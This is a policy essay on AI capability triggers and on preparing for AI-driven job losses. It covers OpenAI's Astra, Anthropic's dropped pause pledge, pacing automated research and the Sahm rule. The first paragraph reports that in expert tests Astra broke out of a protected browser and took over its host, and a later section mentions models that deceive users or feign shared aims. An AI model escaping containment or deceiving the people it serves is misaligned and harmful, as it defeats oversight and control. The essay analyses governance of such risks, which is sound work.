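OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer.

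OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, after less than four weeks of work prompted by the first warning. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for people defending systems. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch those requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level and reports much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

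The rule had become more permissive since 2023. Under the version Karnofsky describes, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Under the 2026 version, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That judgment may be right, but "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI more discretion than a required score would.

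An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also contributed to the company's longest pauses, although Astra was not involved in it. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold would have achieved without this accident.

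The table summarises how the companies' main commitments fared, according to their own documents.

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse | Held, with a narrower security standard |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready, whatever rivals do | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: delay if it clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have contained the risk | Adopted in February 2026 to replace the broader pledge |
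| OpenAI: stronger safeguards while it develops a Critical model | Held, with some work paused |
| OpenAI: release a Critical model only with sufficient safeguards | Held, in OpenAI's own judgement |

The commitments that the companies kept required protections they could build while still releasing their models. Anthropic dropped its only commitment that could have forced it to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued.

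### RAND's doubt about "trip wires"

Sarma and colleagues doubt that capability thresholds will trigger strategic responses automatically. AI has passed professional examinations, mastered tests that its developers expected to remain difficult for years, and spread to consumers very quickly. None of these led to a dramatic change in policy, though each would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. Sarma and colleagues explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, without committing to particular responses.

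Their examples show that impressive results do not change policy by themselves. They are weaker evidence about triggers, because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. Anthropic and OpenAI's record is more relevant, and it is mixed. The same review also recommends "concrete" triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The two positions are compatible if the trigger starts a reassessment and officials then choose the response. But officials can decide to do nothing, which is how the earlier milestones passed without effect.

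The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. It describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its users or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to do. This is a fair warning against moving a threshold whenever AI reaches it. But someone writing in 2026 can choose triggers that have already been met, and the ones people wrote in 2020 might have been poor. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for self-copying that it later judged too low and abandoned.

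Governments did respond to AI capabilities in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, because officials found that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials seem to have improvised these restrictions rather than applied a rule agreed beforehand.

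Deciding in advance also helps when several governments or companies have to act together. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disputes about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. AI companies publish quite different thresholds, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want states to check and enforce the companies' commitments. Even then, a trigger works only if the official who is alerted has the power to act.

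### Pacing automated research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies proposed preparing for the danger that Anthropic had cited when it dropped its pledge. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. "Pacing" means being able to control the speed of AI research, whether or not anyone decides to slow it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists.

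The signatories want international coordination because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to two countries racing when both would prefer restraint. A shared trigger could help, because each company would know that its rivals had to respond at the same point. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers from the letter that many insiders expect automated research to accelerate soon and are frightened of the result. That inference is reasonable, although the signatories may be more worried than their colleagues.

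The Institute for Progress, which included preparations for very rapid progress among its low-regret measures, outlined a rule that would apply once a company's use of AI to automate AI research passed a set threshold. The company would then have to move resources away from the riskiest work. Its researchers and chips could keep working on safety or useful products, so it would lose less than under a halt and have less reason to deny that it had crossed the threshold.

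Much AI research has more than one use, so a company might meet the requirement by relabelling a project. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. Electricity meters could show whether a data centre was training a model, but not whether the training was for safety, so an inspector would have to see how the company divided its computing power and what each large project was for.

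### Working through one trigger

A government that wanted to adopt this design could borrow its threshold from Anthropic. The company's policy requires its most demanding safeguards when a model could compress two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is just below that threshold. But METR compared the new pace with the pace before October 2025, not the 2018–2024 pace. If progress just before October 2025 was already 10 percent faster than in 2018–2024, the figure becomes 2.1, which crosses the threshold. METR also attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI, so counting only AI's contribution would lower the figure. A usable rule would have to specify the benchmarks, the baseline and how to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

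Who measures the capability matters just as much. Anthropic has the best data, but it would face new duties if it found that it had crossed the capability threshold. METR has less to lose from such a finding, but it depends on Anthropic for access. A public evaluator with its own right of access would therefore be a better choice than either.

The government then has to decide how sure it must be. By the same logic as the break-even rule, it should respond if

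q > F / (F + M)

where q is the chance that the company has really crossed the threshold, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If one treats METR's interval as a probability distribution and ignores the problems with the baseline, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is roughly 40 percent. Suppose a miss costs 10 units. (The costs in this example are invented.)

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Respond if q is above | Respond at 40 percent? |
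|---|---|---|---|
| Move resources away from the riskiest research for three months | 2 | 17% | Yes |
| Halt all AI development for three months | 20 | 67% | No |

If the rule required 95 percent confidence before any response, the government would do nothing in this case, even though moving resources would be worth the risk. OpenAI responded to Astra in stages. It tightened its internal controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, and made the formal designation after further tests. Governments could likewise tie several responses to one measurement, each with its own standard of proof.

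The response also has to come in time. METR's study took eleven weeks. If officials need four more weeks to reach a decision and the company needs another four to move its staff and computing power, the response takes 19 weeks. At twice its old pace, the company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 38 weeks. If the first really dangerous system appears six months after the company crosses the threshold, the government has about seven weeks to spare. If it appears after three months, the response is six weeks late.

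Preparation can shorten this considerably. With monthly data from the company, a draft order and a rehearsed plan, the same steps might take four weeks, one week and two weeks, or seven in total. The government could also lower the threshold to 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval. This would give more warning but also more false alarms, and the lower threshold would almost certainly have been crossed already, so it makes sense only for the least burdensome responses.

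### Who could make a trigger binding?

Without an outside authority, each company can choose its own baseline and standard of proof. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body for AI, which could set both for all the leading companies and update the tests faster than a legislature could. Anthropic also thinks that outsiders should ultimately decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until there is regulation, standards bodies and auditors could review those arguments under voluntary arrangements. That would help expose weak arguments, but a voluntary body could not stop a company that decided to leave.

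The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has the same weakness. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures requires a company to slow down or stop when its AI reaches a given capability. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

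Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and five days later he announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. If the force recommends making companies report security breaches, that could lead to a legal duty to do so, which the accord does not impose. If the companies let them, the accord's auditors could start sooner by checking each new model against the thresholds its developer has already published, and reporting any threshold that the developer changed shortly before a model reached it.

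## Preparing for sudden job losses

Public agencies measure unemployment every month, so governments can track job losses without relying on AI companies. This makes labour policy the area where waiting for evidence looks most reasonable. A finance ministry does not need to decide whether AI will automate office work in 2028 or 2045 if it can monitor employment and wages and start paying support when they fall.

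Sarma and colleagues accept this for the payments but not for the systems that deliver them, which take years of legislation and administrative work. They also argue for building those systems early because voters will keep supporting investment in AI only if they believe the government can manage the disruption. If the government neglects workers, it could eventually lose that support.

Waiting to pay therefore works only if the data give a clear warning and the money can follow quickly. Neither is certain.

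### What the jobs data show

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported it in 2025 in a study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The same gap would appear if firms hired fewer graduates or if employment grew faster among the peers, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19 percent of these young workers.

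Some researchers attribute part of the fall in entry-level jobs to remote work. New graduates learn much of a job from the people around them, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home may prefer recruits who need less teaching. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, and both may have contributed.

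Data for the whole economy are even less decisive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for the American economy to 2030 but assigns them no probabilities. "Cognitive" jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers by 2030 |
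|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment down by 4% |
| Extreme change | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

Cognitive jobs make up roughly three-fifths of American employment, so the extreme scenario implies national unemployment above 10 percent. That figure may be too low, because the model leaves out the layoffs that follow when unemployed people spend less.

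Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects so far would be expected whether AI's influence stays modest or a much larger change has only just begun. These small effects are therefore weak evidence that a government can safely wait to prepare. If the extreme scenario is right, a government that waits until it can tell which scenario is unfolding will have at most two or three years left, which is about how long the preparations take.

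### Why the money would come late

In its June framework for economic policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not keep up with claims during the last sudden shock, the pandemic. States took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has lengthened payments in states with high unemployment, but its triggers can act late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

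Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI puts 2 million people out of work within a few months and each should receive an extra $2,000 a month. A six-month delay in these payments would withhold $24 billion. Families would have spent much of it on food and rent, and spending drops sharply when benefits run out, according to research that Anthropic cites. Some of the harm would last much longer than the delay. Workers whose skills fall out of demand can earn less for years, and their health and families suffer too, according to an interview in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It* that draws on studies of American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

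According to the same interview, AI will probably spread its job losses across more regions than Chinese competition did. Any scheme triggered by a rise in one state's unemployment would then be less effective, because national job losses could be large without any single state's unemployment looking unusual.

### RAND's 26 games

RAND has rehearsed such a crisis with people who might have to manage one. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) summarise 26 games from its *Infinite Potential* series, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The organisers presented a plausible crisis caused by AGI and asked the players to reason through a response. Some games used a scenario called "Economic Crisis" and others one called "Business and Civil Society". A game typically lasted two hours and had ten to sixteen players. The players, from Asia, Europe and the United States, included people who had served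 in government, led companies or civil-society groups, specialised in AI policy or worked at think tanks.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond. They also thought the tax system unsuited to an economy that grows without employing more people, because income tax would bring in less just as demand for public spending rose sharply. They found no easy way to handle competition with China, since adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly might leave the country behind economically.

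Shenk and colleagues recommend monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency fiscal tools in advance, to start when displacement crosses a threshold. They also want governments to try out shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care before a crisis leaves no time for debate. Sarma and colleagues favour a more cautious use of thresholds, although both reports come from RAND. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because thresholds for AI capability are hard to define and companies hold the evidence, whereas unemployment has an established definition and a public agency measures it.

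Games of this kind are good at exposing gaps. A two-hour game can reveal, for example, that a former treasury official and a former labour official each assume the other's department would send the money. Rich Girven, who helped to write the report, describes the platform elsewhere as a way to rehearse the response before a crisis arrives. The games cannot show how likely mass displacement is, because players had to assume it from the start. Nor can they show that a basic income would work, because no player actually received one. The similar conclusions reached across so many games are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the players were responding to the same two scenarios. An AI tool produced the first synthesis of their discussions, which researchers then reviewed.

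### OpenAI's industrial policy

AI companies have published the most detailed plans for paying displaced workers. OpenAI released a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Its most ambitious proposal is a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, then pay the returns to all citizens. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to fund it. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size each year hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value.

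Such a fund would do little for someone who loses a job in 2028. If the companies covered were worth $10 trillion, they would contribute $250 billion a year, or about $735 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value annually, each person would get $29 in the first year and roughly $290 in the tenth, before any growth in share prices. Very rapid growth would raise these figures, but hardly enough to replace a salary within a few years. Anthropic concedes that its own plan for individual capital accounts has the same limitation and has to start early because such accounts grow slowly.

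OpenAI also wants governments to rely more on taxing capital. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes its suggestions, which include higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the rich, and possibly taxes on automated labour. The urgency depends on growth. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, both invented rates. If output is 100 and labour receives 60 percent of it, revenue is 24. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output is 132 and labour's share is 45 percent, so revenue rises to 28.7, although it falls as a share of output. If labour's share fell as far but output grew by only 8 percent, revenue would fall to 23.5, and far more people would need support. The players' fear of shrinking revenue is therefore most justified if AI replaces workers without making the economy much richer.

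The paper proposes incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff, trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and benefits that rise automatically when job losses do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), these benefits would include wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, and would phase out once conditions stabilised.

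OpenAI has an interest in these proposals. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the paper, and Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) treats the document as marketing for a company under pressure to live up to its own hype. The proposal for the fund is least specific about how much OpenAI would have to contribute. The fund would also give every voter a financial stake in AI companies, and so a reason to oppose rules that cut those companies' profits. This conflict of interest is a reason to judge each proposal separately and to have someone other than OpenAI work out the details, but it doesn't make automatic benefits a bad idea. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects, several of them on taxes and benefits. The projects share $1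 million and up to $1 million in computing credits, and will report in 2027.

### An automatic trigger, worked through

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known rule for detecting a sudden rise in unemployment in 2019, as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. The Sahm rule is met when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the past year.

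Suppose unemployment has been 4.0 percent for a year and then rises by 0.3 points a month, to 4.3, 4.6 and 4.9 percent. The three-month average rises from 4.0 to 4.1, 4.3 and 4.6 percent. By the third month the average is 0.6 points above its low, which is enough to trigger payments as soon as the figures come out. About 1.5 million more people are then unemployed, in a labour force of 170 million. If payments instead began only at 10 percent unemployment, the level at which Anthropic would expand temporary income support, it would take 20 months to reach that level at the same pace.

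The table applies the Sahm rule to this case and four others, all invented.

| What happens | Largest rise above the past year's low | Do payments start? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises by 0.3 points a month | 0.6 points by the third month | Yes |
| Unemployment rises by 0.03 points a month for five years | 0.36 points | No |
| Unemployment among 12 million workers aged 22–25 rises from 7% to 13% | 0.42 points | No |
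| An occupation of 2 million loses 30% of its jobs, and half of those affected find other work | 0.18 points | No |
| A million full-time workers have to accept part-time jobs | 0 points | No |

In the second case, about 3 million more people are out of work after five years, but the rule is never met because unemployment rises too little each year. A second trigger, set at a fixed unemployment rate of 5.5 percent, would start payments after 50 months. The last case resembles a slow scenario in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, in which underemployment and unstable incomes spread, but headline unemployment doesn't rise enough to prompt a response. Only data on hours and earnings would show these problems.

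Job losses among the young are also easy to miss because people who return to university and stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If a third of the newly unemployed in the third case did this, the rise would be 0.28 points instead of 0.42. The gap that the Stanford researchers found would not meet the rule either. If the most exposed jobs would otherwise employ 2 million people aged 22 to 25, a shortfall of 19 percent is 380,000 people, or 0.22 percent of the labour force.

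Applying the same threshold to each age group would not solve this, because surveys reach too few people in each. With 4,000 respondents and 7 percent unemployment, chance typically moves the monthly figure by about 0.4 points. Averaging over three months helps, but a 0.5-point threshold would still produce frequent false alarms. A 2-point threshold would be safer and would still be met in the third case. The Progressive Policy Institute is using one of OpenAI's grants to design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out after broad changes in an occupation.

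Even when governments detect job losses, benefits may not reach the people who need them. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of earnings, so extending it would not help a graduate who has never been hired. Anthropic suggests monthly payments that would also cover new entrants to the workforce who have looked for work for some time without finding it.

OpenAI would tie its trigger to displacement caused by AI, which seems a mistake. Somebody would have to decide how much of a fall in hiring was due to AI and how much to remote work, which economists still dispute. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a proposal to expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, whether or not they can prove that AI took their jobs. A general trigger, such as the Sahm rule, may also be well timed for AI. AI Frontiers'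 *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, the Sahm rule would start payments when most of the losses occur.

Governments need a different rule for ending the payments. If unemployment jumps from 4 to 7 percent and stays there, then after little more than a year the lowest level of the past year will also be 7 percent, and the indicator will return to zero although nobody has gone back to work. Unemployment would be stable, but too high for people to manage for long without help. A better rule would withdraw the extra benefits as unemployment fell back towards its earlier level, and would require legislators to vote on a longer-term scheme if it had not fallen back within, say, eighteen months.

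False alarms are a smaller problem. The Sahm rule signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but none followed. Automatic payments would have gone mostly to people who were unemployed anyway, and a legal cap on total payments would have limited the cost.

### What to build on any timeline

Modern systems for processing benefit claims are the strongest candidate for a low-regret measure, since the next ordinary recession will also send millions of people to apply for benefits. Faster statistics on hiring, hours and pay by age and occupation are the next strongest. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to interpret them, and reporting duties for AI companies, including itself. A measure that takes effect only when conditions set in law are met costs little until then. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of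 Economic Research, also looks for policies that hold up under different assumptions about AI's effects.

The value of retraining depends more on when transformative AI arrives. The evidence on traditional government programmes is mixed, according to Anthropic, while short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes considerably. Even a good course is wasted if AI soon does the job it leads to. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work is 34 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, which favours training people as electricians rather than as analysts. But the model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, so that advice may not hold after 2030.

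Tax credits for firms that keep their staff are riskier. They can preserve jobs through a temporary shock, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business. If the demand for human labour falls permanently, the credits would tie people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing. The wealth fund and the shift towards taxing capital are worth designing in detail now, because both would take years to set up. A government can decide on their size later, once it knows how much growth AI brings and who receives it.

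If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, most of these systems will not be ready for the job losses that might follow. The quickest fallback is a flat payment through the tax agency. In 2020 the first American pandemic payments reached bank accounts within three weeks of the law's passage, though people who had not filed tax returns often waited longer. Congress could authorise another such payment in advance, to be triggered by the Sahm rule. Much of the money would go to people who still had jobs, but most of those who had lost theirs would receive it before the states finished processing their unemployment claims.
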